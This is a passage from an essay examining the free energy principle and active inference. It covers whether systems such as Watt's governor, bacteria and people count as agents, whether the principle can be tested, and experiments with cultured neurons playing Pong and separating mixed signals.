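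Biehl and colleagues object to the claim that agents that minimise free energy have to emerge wherever something persists. They stress that their objections don't affect work that assumes such an agent from the start, as the planning models of active inference do.

### Averages and histories

The "average flow" in the argument's fourth step is like the average rate at which a room's temperature changes across all the moments when a thermometer reads 18 degrees. The room is warming at some of those moments and cooling at others, so the average may be close to zero. On a particular evening when the heating has just come on, though, the room may be warming quickly. What the room does next depends on its recent history, which the average discards.

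Aguilera and colleagues found that the average flow of the external states differs from the movement of the most likely external state, even in systems with the required symmetry. To a first approximation, the average flow is zero, while the most likely state keeps moving as the blanket changes. They also simulated small systems with random influences of plus or minus 0.1. The course they computed from the average flow drifted from the true one because it missed the fluctuations and the errors accumulated. Reducing the noise a hundredfold didn't help. With weak coupling, the two courses agreed only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it, which rules out action.

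In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. They disputed the critique's treatment of surprisal and free energy, particularly the slopes and minima of these quantities, and said the exchange had improved the field's understanding of the principle.

Proponents can also retreat to the claim that inference appears only on average, much as neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, from which we can infer little about what any one organism will do. The comparison seems fair, and it's especially damaging for an account of purpose, because we want to know whether this cat is waiting for this mouse. We can't learn that from an average over every occasion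 when a cat sees an empty hole.

### Paths instead of states

The 2022 formulation answers some of these objections better by replacing states at a moment with paths, or whole histories. If the inside and outside never influence each other directly, the internal path is independent of the external path, given the starting states and the full history of the blanket. This requires neither a steady state nor any condition on solenoidal flow. It also handles the cat example, because someone who knew the starting states and had the complete record of what reached the cat's eyes would learn nothing more about the mouse from the cat's memory.

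This repairs the second step, probably for good. The third and fourth steps still need an argument that the inside performs inference. In ordinary variational inference, a system reduces the divergence between its belief and the correct one. In the principle's equations this divergence is zero by definition, so the system can't be moved by reducing it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty and ask whether talk of inference is then "just teleological window-dressing".

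They answer with a result about Bayesian filters, algorithms that keep updating an estimate of something hidden, such as a car's position in a navigation system. They describe the system by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on, and assume smooth Gaussian noise. The most likely path of the internal states then obeys the equation of such a filter. They say this takes the argument beyond the claim that the system behaves "as if" it were making inferences.

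The result is stronger than a definition, because engineers use these filters to estimate real quantities. It is exact only for linear flows, and for others it holds over short intervals. It resembles the derivation of PID control in that one equation fits two descriptions. An engineer who builds a filter connects its output to something that uses the estimate. The derivation doesn't show that anything in a cell or a candle uses the internal state as an estimate.

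### From tracking to pursuing

Even if every step holds, the argument so far shows only that a thing's internal states correspond to what is outside it now, as the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to the temperature of a room. The correspondence also runs both ways, and Friston and his co-authors note that we could swap the labels and say that the external states track the internal ones. Few people would conclude that a room wants something from its thermostat, although by the same mathematics the room infers the thermostat's state.

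Active states also move down the slope of surprisal, so they return the system to probable states, and this return is the closest the derivation comes to a goal. Friston and colleagues accordingly refer to "the goal states encoded by the steady-state density". The density has one advantage over a tally of past behaviour, because it describes where the dynamics lead. A thermostat newly installed in a cold house has a density centred on 21 degrees before the room has ever been that warm. But the dynamics of the thermostat with the stuck relay lead to 30 degrees, so on this reading 30 degrees is its goal.

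To get purposive behaviour in a simulation of handwriting, the literature adds a generative model that is false about the forces on the simulated arm. The arm obeys Newton's laws, but its modellers gave it a model in which a set of points attracts its finger one after another. Its reflexes cancel the errors between the predicted and the sensed movement, so the arm makes the predicted movements, and the result looks like a string of letters. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, the model "is not a description of the true external states". In the derivation, by contrast, the generative model is the steady-state density, so it is accurate by construction.

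The general argument about future behaviour comes at the end of the same paper. Friston and his co-authors concede that their account up to that point is incomplete, because it covers only responses over limited periods. They then assume that random fluctuations in the thing's own states are vanishingly small, so that its sensory history determines how it will act. Under this assumption, they derive that its most likely course of action is the one with the lowest expected free energy, the same score that ranks the rat's plans in the maze.

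The assumption of low noise is not specific to things with goals. Such "precise particles" are described as obeying the laws of classical mechanics, and the motion of the planets is a textbook case. A thing can also have a most likely path without comparing paths, as the example of the thrown ball showed.

The goal enters when they interpret risk, the term in the score that measures how far the external events that follow from an action diverge from a distribution over external paths. In the derivation, this distribution gives the probability of each course of events around the thing, whatever the thing does. They observe that people often call it "prior preferences", because it supplies the priors of the generative model. But the most probable course of events around a prisoner is that the cell door stays locked, and it would be strange to infer that the prisoner prefers it locked.

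To turn this forecast into a preference, we have to assume that the system acts to fulfil it rather than simply revising it. To get planning as well, we have to assume that the system's predictions of each action's results affect which action it takes. Engineers can make both assumptions true. Friston and colleagues explain that, in systems people build, the priors in the generative model define the steady state, so the preference comes first and the behaviour follows from it. For a bacterium, the derivation starts from the behaviour and arrives at a density. It gives no reason to think that anything in the bacterium represents that density or uses it to select actions.

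## Whether everything becomes an agent

One complaint about active inference is that it turns everything into an agent. An observer who is free to choose the generative model, including its preferences, can describe almost anything as minimising free energy. This is a looser use of the mathematics than the derivation from persistence, which Aguilera and colleagues found covers few systems exactly. If a description of this looser kind is enough to make something an agent, then pendulums and steam engines are agents, and calling a cat an agent no longer distinguishes it from a pendulum.

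Defenders mostly accept that the description applies to a very wide range of systems. They deny that this is enough to make a system an agent, and they add conditions that a real agent has to meet. Each condition should exclude a device that regulates an engine and include a person planning dinner. A bacterium looking for food is a harder case, and reasonable people disagree about it.

### The Watt governor

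James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representation, because the equations for how the arms and the engine affect each other's motion seem to explain everything the governor does.

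Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, gave the same device an active inference description. The observation is the angle of the arms, ψ, and x is a hidden state of the engine that supposedly produces it. The generative model is

ψ = x + z and x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w.

Here z and w are noise, ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle, and α is how quickly the model expects x to return to that angle. Let μ be the estimate of x, μ′ its estimated rate of change, and π_z and π_w the precisions of the two noises. The part of the free energy that depends on the errors is

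½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²].

Suppose the arms settle at 60 degrees but currently stand at 64, both precisions are 1, and the estimate has stopped changing. If α is 0.1, the best estimate is 63.96. It stays close to the reading and leaves an error of only 0.04 degrees to drive action, so the equations describe passive inference. If α is 10, the best estimate is 60.04, the error is 3.96 degrees, and the same equations describe regulation. These errors match those in the thermostat example because α² multiplies π_w, and the product has the same effect as the prior's precision did there.

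To recover the governor's usual equation, Baltieri and colleagues make α so large that the estimate stays at ψ₀. They also set the sensor's precision to k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k is a constant relating the arms to the engine's torque, so in their model a heavier flywheel makes the sensor less reliable. With convenient values for the remaining constants, the action changes at the rate −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀), which is the standard equation for the engine's changing speed near equilibrium.

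The match is exact, but other generative models also produce it. If α is 1 and both precisions are 2k/I, the best estimate lies halfway between the reading and ψ₀. The error is then half as large but has twice the weight, so the action is the same as long as the estimate settles quickly. When the arms stand at 64 degrees, one observer can say that the governor believes they are at 60, and another that it believes they are at 62. Both observers will predict the same motion, and nothing in the machine makes either description correct.

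Nothing independent of the governor's behaviour fixes its preference either. The arms settle at an angle ψ₀ given by cos ψ₀ = G/k, where G is the torque from the engine's load. When G is half of k, the angle is 60 degrees. If the owner connects more machinery and G rises to 0.6 of k, the arms settle at about 53 degrees and the engine runs roughly 9 per cent slower. An owner who wanted a constant speed would consider this a failure. But because ψ₀ changes with the load, in the active inference description the governor now prefers 53 degrees and has what it prefers, much like the thermostat with the stuck relay.

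Baltieri and colleagues also say we could equally treat the engine as the agent, acting to control its observations of the governor. They suggest that an asymmetry in how the two interact might determine which is the agent, but leave that for later work. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* offers one asymmetry. If a thing's own motion has almost no random fluctuation and its surroundings are noisy, the thing appears to seek its preferred sensations and the surroundings do not. This might distinguish a fish from the sea, but it doesn't help much with the governor and the engine, because both are heavy iron machines with little random motion.

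Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a "category mistake". The model's noise terms express an observer's uncertainty, and the large α is an observer's assumption. They compare the mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before applying the right force. They still recommend active inference as a mathematical language that connects results from control theory, cybernetics and psychology.

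This seems right about the governor, but some systems do contain a generative model. A programmer can write one into a robot, and the simulated agents that planned routes across grids had theirs in memory. But as with the PID controller, an accurate description of a system in these terms is not evidence that it contains a model.

### A goal for every behaviour

A single steam engine might be an unrepresentative example. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a general result about as-if agents. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The paper leaves open whether any as-if agent is really an agent.

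They imagine an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any experiment could reveal. The observer ignores the system's real surroundings and looks for an imaginary environment that reacts to the system's outputs, supplies its inputs, and sometimes registers a success that the system can't see. If no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success there, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and was trying to succeed.

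Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, and it is easy to build one. In an environment where a coin toss alone decides success, the governor and a stone each succeed with a probability of one half. No behaviour does better, so both are optimal. We can therefore say, without contradiction, that the stone wants the coin to land heads and believes that it can't affect the toss.

One could object that this interpretation is worthless because it fits every behaviour equally. A stricter version would require an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the system is deterministic.

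A simplified governor shows how to construct one. At each step it reads "fast" or "slow", then closes the valve after "fast" and opens it after "slow". Suppose the environment produces the two readings at random. After each action, a coin toss gives an even chance of success, but the tosses end permanently once an action breaks the rule. A governor that always follows the rule has a success probability of 1/2 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on, approaching 1. One that first breaks the rule on the third step can't do better than 3/4. A governor that would break it only after some rare sequence of readings also has a slightly lower chance of success, because that sequence might occur before the first success. The governor's actual behaviour is therefore the only optimal one.

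The recipe works just as well for a governor whose valve has jammed open, if we change the rule to "leave the valve open", and for a stone, with the rule "do nothing". In each case we copy the behaviour into the environment and define the goal as conforming to it, so the goal adds no information beyond the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a real agent this way will rarely, if ever, be fruitful.

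Random behaviour fails the test because it can't be the only optimal behaviour in any environment. If a roulette wheel's mixture of red and black were optimal somewhere, always landing on red would be optimal there too. The test therefore sorts systems by whether they are deterministic, not by whether they have a purpose. A clock passes and a roulette wheel fails, though the 1943 scheme denied purpose to both. A person who sometimes chooses at random also fails.

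Limits on memory can change this result. For example, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with a probability of one half at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other rule available to him does as well. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits of this kind may help separate more natural interpretations from contrived ones, but they have only started on the problem.

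Even with less contrived goals, a system's behaviour doesn't determine its beliefs. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step. It enters room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails, but it can't tell the rooms apart. From then on, action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y. Only the first success counts, so the choice of action matters only if the system is in Y, and the best choice is always B. An observer can describe the system as updating on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, which McGregor and colleagues call "value-laden filtering", and so as certain that it is in Y. Another observer can explain the same behaviour by changing the goal so that X offers no second success, and attributing to the system an ordinary 90 per cent belief that it is in X.

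These results don't show that the free energy principle itself is empty. McGregor and colleagues point out that they consider every belief that fits a system's behaviour, whereas researchers working on the principle usually look for one privileged belief, tied to the system's internal states and actual surroundings. But if a deterministic system counts as an agent whenever its behaviour is optimal for some goal, no observation of its behaviour could show that it isn't an agent.

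Dennett answers that treating something as an agent is much more productive for some systems than for others. The equations of motion predict the governor's behavior at least as well as attributing goals to it does. If a woman is running for a train and the escalator stops, we can predict that she will take the stairs, which we could hardly work out from physics. Productivity separates these clear cases in roughly the right way. For the bacterium, though, it seems to depend on how much biochemistry the observer knows, which is a strange thing for agency to depend on. McGregor and colleagues' framework includes no measure of productivity.

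### Conditions inside the system

The other way to exclude the governor is to set a condition on the system as well as on its behaviour. In 2018, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguished mere active inference from adaptive active inference. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam show mere active inference when they gradually fall into step, since we can describe each as inferring the other's state through the beam. In adaptive active inference, an organism can change its own relation to its surroundings, using a model that includes the consequences of its actions.

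The governor fails this condition because its linkage fixes how the valve responds to the arms. A person meets it easily. A bacterium changes its relation to its surroundings when it swims away from a place with little food, but it may do so by a rule as fixed as the governor's. To classify it, we would have to know whether anything in the bacterium represents the consequences of swimming away.

A related distinction is between being a model and having one. The governor is a model of the engine in Conant and Ashby's sense, because each engine speed corresponds to a valve opening, but it doesn't have a model that it could use for anything else. A person can think about tomorrow's journey while sitting at home, which is a good reason to say that people have models. Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz argued in 2022 that the difference is better understood as a continuum. That is plausible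 for the bacterium, but if being a model is the bottom of the continuum, the governor is on it too, and we still need to know what increases further up. It seems reasonable to suggest that what increases is the freedom to use the model away from the thing it models.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* draws its line according to which of a particle's states influence which others. A "strange" particle is one with negligible noise whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. Its internal states can register what the particle does only through its senses, so it has to infer its own actions as it infers everything else. Friston and his co-authors give the example of a fish that appears to an observer to be hunting for food, while the fish itself believes that the water happens to carry it to where the food is.

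The governor comes close to meeting the definition of "strange". In Baltieri and colleagues' equations, the estimate responds directly to the arm angle, while the valve affects it only through the engine. The definition also requires different sensory histories to produce different internal ones, so that internal states can encode beliefs. The model meets this requirement when α is 1, but not in the limit where α is very large, because the estimate then stays at 60 degrees whatever the reading. Both versions predict the same motion, so whether the governor is strange depends on the observer's choice of α.

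The bacterium is probably a strange particle too. Friston and his co-authors are deliberately vague about how far ahead such a particle's model reaches, and they mention chemotaxis, movement along a chemical gradient, as an example of largely reflexive behaviour with a short horizon. A person would be at the other end of the range. If so, the person and the bacterium are both strange, and they differ in the length of their horizons. Friston and his co-authors also hedge most of their claims about agency with phrases such as "look as if", so they may not be offering a test of real agency.

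Earlier work treated any particle with a Markov blanket as having beliefs about its surroundings. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) correct this in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*. They define a particle by its blanket alone and call it cognitive only if its internal paths also encode such beliefs, so under their definition a particle can exist without making inferences.

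Sandved-Smith and Da Costa then explain why the fish can't tell that it is swimming. It has beliefs about its surroundings and its actions but none about its own internal states, so it can't represent those states as the cause of its actions. A metacognitive particle has a second layer of internal states that encodes beliefs about the first. In an active metacognitive particle, the second layer can also alter the first, for example by raising the precision of a belief, which they compare to paying attention. They suggest that the sense of agency is a belief that one's own internal states cause one's actions.

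The ordinary governor has no second layer, but an engineer could add a device that monitors its internal state and adjusts its sensitivity, as self-tuning controllers do. The result would seem to meet much of the formal definition of active metacognition, yet few people would say it had a sense of agency. The condition may also be too demanding as a test of purpose, because a rat looking for food is pursuing a goal whether or not it has beliefs about its beliefs. However, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa were trying to explain the sense of agency, and something can have a purpose without any sense of having one.

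### Planning as the dividing line

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, propose a condition that depends less on an observer's choices. They compare three kinds of generative model, starting with one for a simplified creature based on the bacterium *E. coli*. The creature expects to find nutrient at its receptors and registers an error when there is little. It can "run" (swim straight) or "tumble" (turn in a random direction). It runs if the error is smaller than it was a moment ago and tumbles if the error has grown.

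This rule tends to take the creature towards food, but the creature compares only the present with the recent past, never what would happen if it ran with what would happen if it tumbled. Because it remembers nothing earlier, a trivial dip in nutrient can make it tumble out of a rich stream, and it can't map where it has been. Corcoran and colleagues add that real *E. coli* are much more complicated and integrate chemical information over time.

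The second kind of model has layers that track slower changes, such as the cycle of day and night. It lets an organism prepare for conditions before they arrive. This anticipation doesn't require planning. A horse, for instance, grows its winter coat in response to seasonal changes in day length, without deciding anything about the winter.

Only the third kind evaluates the expected free energy of alternative actions, using a model of each one's consequences. This lets a person buy food when they are not hungry. Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for systems that can detach themselves from the present in this way, which includes the person but excludes the governor and the simplified bacterium.

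Proponents of the free energy principle have since used much the same criterion to separate kinds of purpose. A cup of tea cools to the temperature of the room, and natural selection tends to fit organisms to their surroundings. We can describe both processes as minimising free energy, and both have a typical end, but neither involves a prediction of what would happen if things went differently. Someone who takes a tablet to bring down a fever does so partly because of such a prediction. On this view, a system has goals in the full sense only if its model has enough temporal depth to cover the results of actions it might not take.

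The criterion sorts cases sensibly, but it is strict. Many people would say that a bacterium swimming up a gradient is seeking food, and a defender of the criterion has to call this a lesser kind of purpose. The phrase "the depth of the generative model" also raises a problem. The environment built for the simplified governor never ends, and success in it depends on the whole sequence of actions, so an observer could attribute a model of unlimited depth to the governor. Depth excludes the governor only if the model has to be part of the system and affect what the system does.

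Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that describing a system as minimising free energy does not guarantee that it "actually implements any such computation". Their criterion for cognition requires the system to perform the computation. Otherwise, a bacterium that merely behaved as if it compared futures would count as cognitive.

### Systems that make their own controls

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) puts the dividing line somewhere else. It argues that free energy accounts can't by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries and controls, since pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have a probabilistic steady state. It cites Kirchhoff and colleagues as a recent example of making agency universal, which seems a little unfair because their paper tried to separate pendulums from organisms.

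López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, as Nave's bacterium does. It is goal-directed if its organisation favours outcomes that keep it viable. It is an agent if something it produces internally anticipates the future and changes how it interacts with its surroundings in advance. It is open-ended if it can also rebuild the variables and norms that define its options. They stress that the four are not successive evolutionary stages, and that some systems meet only a few of them.

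The governor fails at once because a workshop made its parts and the builder decided what it should measure and what counts as success. A bacterium makes its own receptors and the motors that drive its flagella, so it looks autonomous and goal-directed. Whether it is an agent depends on whether it anticipates anything. A person meets all four conditions.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several provisional measures to make this testable. One of them, the Semantic Closure Index, covers the parts of a system that turn a signal into an effect. Each part is weighted by its importance to the system's viability. The index is the share of the total weight belonging to parts that the system itself maintains and whose disturbance disrupts its control. If an organism has three parts weighted 5, 3 and 2, and only the first two meet both conditions, its index is 0.8. The governor's index is 0 because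 a person has to replace its linkage when it wears out.

The Anticipatory Modulation Index is more doubtful. It measures how much a system's internal, future-oriented variables improve our prediction of its action beyond what present stimuli and past states allow. But if a system is deterministic and we know its complete history, that history already determines the action, so the internal variables can't improve the prediction, and the index would be zero even for a perfect planner. In practice nobody has a complete history, so the index might still be informative, but it would partly measure the observer's ignorance of that history.

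The threshold for agency may also be lower than López-Díaz and Gershenson intend. A horse's body grows a winter coat through processes it maintains itself, and the coat changes how the horse exchanges heat with its surroundings before the coldest weather comes. This looks like internally produced anticipation that changes an organism's interaction with the world, yet the horse does not grow its coat on purpose. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that no single signature is enough, so they could reply that their measures would have to agree before anyone called this agency.

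### What is left for free energy to do

A chess program passes the planning test but fails López-Díaz and Gershenson's, because it doesn't maintain any of its own parts. The simplified bacterium fails the planning test but passes theirs, if we suppose that it maintains itself as a real one does. The results differ because planning concerns how a system selects what to do, while self-maintenance concerns whether anything is at stake for the system when it fails.

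Neither condition requires free energy. A chess program that chooses moves by their estimated chances of winning is really searching, even if it has no term for surprisal. We can find out whether a cell repairs its membrane without writing down a generative model. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat active inference as a modelling tool derived from their account of organisation. So in both cases the added condition alone determines which systems count as agents, whether or not we describe them as minimising free energy.

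A defender can reply that the free energy description was never meant to separate agents from other things. Newton's laws apply to both a bird and a thrown stone, and nobody faults them for failing to distinguish the two. Mathematics that applies to everything may still be useful for stating the differences, and expected free energy does give Corcoran and colleagues a precise way to say what a planner evaluates. This is a fair answer to the charge that everything becomes an agent, but it implies that minimising free energy can't be what makes something an agent, just as obeying Newton's laws isn't what makes something a bird.

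Active inference makes a more specific claim about systems that do plan, which is that they score their plans by expected free energy. A rat that did this would value information as well as food. The claim might be false, because a rat might instead compare plans only by how much food they are likely to bring, and visit the signal only when it can use what it learns. Both rats would be planners with goals, and an experimenter could try to tell them apart by offering information that can't change what the rat does next.

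## Whether the principle can be tested

An experiment might show that rats ignore information they can't use, which would mean they don't plan by expected free energy. That result would not refute the free energy principle. People often use "the theory" to mean any one of three claims, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

| Claim | Example | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
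| The mathematical principle | We can describe anything that meets certain conditions as minimising free energy | An error in the proof |
| A hypothesis about how a system works | Rats choose between plans by expected free energy | Evidence that rats choose in some other way |
| A fitted model | This rat's preferences give food a probability of 0.7 | Failed predictions about this rat |

If a fitted model fails to match a rat's behavior, the hypothesis that the rat uses active inference may still be true, because the rat may have different preferences from those the model assumes. Evidence against that hypothesis would not show that the mathematics of the free energy principle is wrong.

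Friston and his co-authors concede in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that the principle is "not falsifiable as a mathematical statement". They compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which a physicist can use to calculate the path of a particular ball but not to learn how to throw one. The free energy principle likewise yields predictions only after someone has specified a generative model. They say that choosing a model commits the modeller to "a specific—and falsifiable—theory".

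They also allow that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that it refers to a definite class of real things. Whether a brain meets the conditions of the proof is an empirical question. If it doesn't, the theorem remains true but doesn't apply to brains. This is a real possibility, because few systems seem to meet the conditions exactly.

### Fitting the model afterwards

The usual objection extends Sun and Firestone's complaint about priors chosen after the event:

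1. Whatever a system does, some generative model describes it as minimising free energy.
2. A modeller may choose the generative model after seeing what the system did.
3. A good fit was therefore available whether or not the system works by active inference.
4. A result supports a claim only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false.
5. So a good fit supports neither the hypothesis that the system works by active inference nor the principle behind it.

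The rat in the maze shows how easily a modeller can fit the model to different results. With a preference of 0.125 for each reading of the signal, the model gave a 54 per cent chance that the rat would visit the signal first, which fits a result of 16 rats out of 30. If only 3 of the 30 do so, the modeller can make the model fit equally well by lowering that preference to about 0.015, and if 27 do, by raising it to about 0.36. Food stays 14 times as probable as an empty arm throughout.

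But the second premise describes a habit that modellers can give up. Suppose 16 of 30 rats visit the working signal, and an experimenter then scrambles it. If the modeller keeps the preference at 0.125, the model predicts that only about 11 rats (37 per cent) will visit. If the rats simply like signals, the number should stay at 16. Either prediction could fail. Thirty rats might be too few to decide between them, but a few hundred should be enough.

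So the objection applies to fits made after the event but not to predictions made before it. Friston and his co-authors treat the principle as mathematics that no experiment could support or refute, and the objection does not change that status.

### Whether falsifiability is the right demand

Some defenders would judge the principle by how much it shortens our descriptions of behaviour. Suppose an animal chooses between left and right 100 times. Recording the choices one by one takes 100 bits. If "it turns towards the food" is right 95 times, listing the five exceptions takes about 33 bits, so the goal saves about 67 bits, minus the bits needed to state it. A goal that someone builds by copying the behaviour, like the one for the jammed governor, saves nothing. By this measure active inference does badly on the thermostat, because a set point and a gain describe it more briefly than a generative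 model does. Active inference might do better on animals that explore, since a reward-learning model may need a separate bonus for curiosity, but researchers would have to compare the two models case by case.

Defenders also compare the principle to natural selection. Anyone can invent a story about how a trait helped our ancestors, but biologists don't reject evolution for that reason, because they have plenty of good evidence about particular traits. Modellers should likewise use priors that have independent support. For instance, experiments suggest that people expect light to come from above, so a researcher can use that prior to explain a new illusion instead of inventing a prior to fit it.

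This is sensible advice about fitted models, but it's a weaker defence of the principle, because natural selection rules some things out. Darwin wrote that his theory would collapse if anyone proved that part of one species had formed exclusively for the good of another. Defenders of the free energy principle have similarly said that the usual active inference account of the brain would be wrong if descending signals carried no predictions about precision. But one could still describe the brain as minimising free energy under some other model.

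Critics also argue that nobody can derive from the free energy principle that an animal learns a model of its surroundings, because the principle would also apply to an organism in perfectly uniform surroundings, which would have nothing to learn. They compare it to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the laws of motion. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to stars, but nobody can derive from it that stars burn hydrogen, since it applies equally well to things that don't.

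Defenders can accept this, give up the derivation and treat active inference as a separate hypothesis about how agents act that needs its own evidence. That seems right, although much of the literature presents active inference as a corollary of the principle. Defenders add that active inference includes some kinds of reward learning as special cases, which they see as a strength. This also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an animal that behaved exactly like one of those reward learners would fit it too.

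*The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) argues that critics and defenders alike have largely misjudged the principle. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between a model's structure, roughly its equations, and its construal, which is what the modeller takes the equations to be about. Andrews would use the name "free energy principle" only for the structure. Asking whether the principle is false would then be like asking whether calculus is false. On this view, the principle doesn't need to be falsifiable, but no experiment could validate it either, which proponents don't always accept.

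Some critics accuse proponents of confusing the map with the territory, a mistake someone would make by looking for a generative model inside Watt's governor. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the accusation is a fallacy because the principle is a model of things that themselves model their surroundings. This reply works only for things that do contain a model of their surroundings, and finding those takes experiments.

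### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers have tried to test these ideas on neurons in a dish in two much-cited experiments. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) connected cultures of cortical neurons, grown from mouse embryos or human stem cells, to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the location and rate of the stimulation indicated the ball's position. Activity in separate "motor" regions moved the paddle up or down.

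After a hit, every electrode delivered the same burst at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at five pulses a second, and the ball set off again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to make their input less surprising, they should come to avoid misses, even without a conventional reward.

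Kagan and colleagues analysed 399 sessions, and neurons played the game in 239 of them. In the control sessions, the paddle responded to an electrode array with culture medium but no cells, to a living culture that received no information about the ball, or to simulated noise. They compared the first five minutes of play with the remaining fifteen. The average rally grew longer only for the neurons playing the game. The human cultures started worse than the arrays without cells and finished better than all the controls.

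A further 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures received the original feedback, others received a silent pause instead, and for a third group the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over time, though those with silent pauses ended up somewhat better than those with no feedback.

Kagan and colleagues tested the hypothesis that neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. It would have counted against this hypothesis if the cultures had failed to improve, or if they had improved just as much without feedback. Neither result would have counted against the mathematical principle, and no one had to fit a generative model to a particular culture to make the prediction.

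The main weakness is that hits and misses differed in more than predictability, so the result could have arisen without the neurons predicting anything. A hit brought 10 pulses in a tenth of a second, and a miss brought about 20 over four seconds. Neuroscientists commonly use bursts at 100 pulses a second to strengthen synapses, so the burst after a hit may have strengthened whichever connections had just moved the paddle to the right place. Alternatively, the stimulation after a miss may have acted like the relay in Ashby's homeostat, disrupting one pattern of activity after another until the culture settled into one that triggered fewer disruptions.

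An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by following every miss with the same four-second pattern of pulses. The neurons should learn much less from this if their learning depends on unpredictability, and about as well as before if disruption is enough.

Kagan and colleagues also used the entropy of the neurons' firing as a proxy for average surprisal. As they predicted, it was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after unpredictable feedback. But random stimulation would probably make firing more varied on any theory. When they adjusted for the number of spikes, however, entropy after the feedback period was higher with silence than with unpredictable stimulation, yet the cultures learned less with silence. If entropy tracks surprisal and the neurons learn by avoiding surprisal, they should have learned more with silence. Kagan and colleagues reasonably caution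 that entropy inside a culture need not match the entropy of the stimulus, but this also makes entropy a poorer guide to free energy.

A non-living gel has since learned to play Pong, in a limited sense. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi describe giving it control of the paddle in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*. Physics World's *Electro-active material 'learns' to play Pong* shows the set-up, in which the ball's position determined which of six regions of the gel received stimulation, and three sensors read the resulting currents. Strong and his co-authors attribute the gel's memory to ions migrating through it. The gel's improvement shows that getting better at Pong is weak evidence of inference, although neurons may improve in a different way. A defender of the principle could reply that the gel minimises free energy too, but then the neurons' success would not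 be evidence of anything special about neurons.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares how much cultures like these learn from a limited amount of play with how much is learned by deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns from reward. A difference in learning speed doesn't show which rule the neurons follow, because two learners can follow the same rule at different speeds. Finding the rule would require fitting a reward-learning model and an active inference model to the same cultures' early sessions and seeing which better predicts the later ones.

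### Neurons that separate two signals

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, used early sessions to predict later ones in a task that involves no action. They acknowledge the complaint that the principle can describe any data, but answer that one can still ask whether it predicts how a particular system will respond.

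Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015), in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, found that cultured rat neurons could learn to separate mixed signals, a task like picking out one voice at a noisy party. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, compared the neurons' responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

In the 2023 experiment, two hidden sources switched on and off randomly and independently, and determined the pulses from 32 electrodes. Each electrode in one group of 16 copied the first source three times out of four and the second source otherwise. The other 16 did the reverse. So when only the first source was on, about 12 electrodes in the first group and 4 in the second delivered a pulse. In each of 100 rounds, the neurons received a pattern every second for 256 seconds and then rested. Over these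 rounds, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other.

Isomura and colleagues modelled each culture as a simple artificial network in which the neurons' firing thresholds correspond to a prior belief about how often the sources are on. The correct prior is 0.5. In simulations, a prior of 0.2 or 0.8 impaired learning. They tried to produce the same effect in living neurons with diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, and bicuculline, which makes them more excitable. Both drugs impaired the specialisation, as the model predicted. On its own, this is weak support, because most theories would predict that sedated or overexcited tissue learns badly.

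The numerical predictions are a tougher test. Isomura and colleagues used the first 10 sessions to estimate each culture's thresholds and starting connections, then calculated how the culture would change over the next 90 if its connections changed to reduce free energy. Across 30 experiments, the predicted connection strengths differed from the estimated ones by less than 4 per cent, and the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in the final session.

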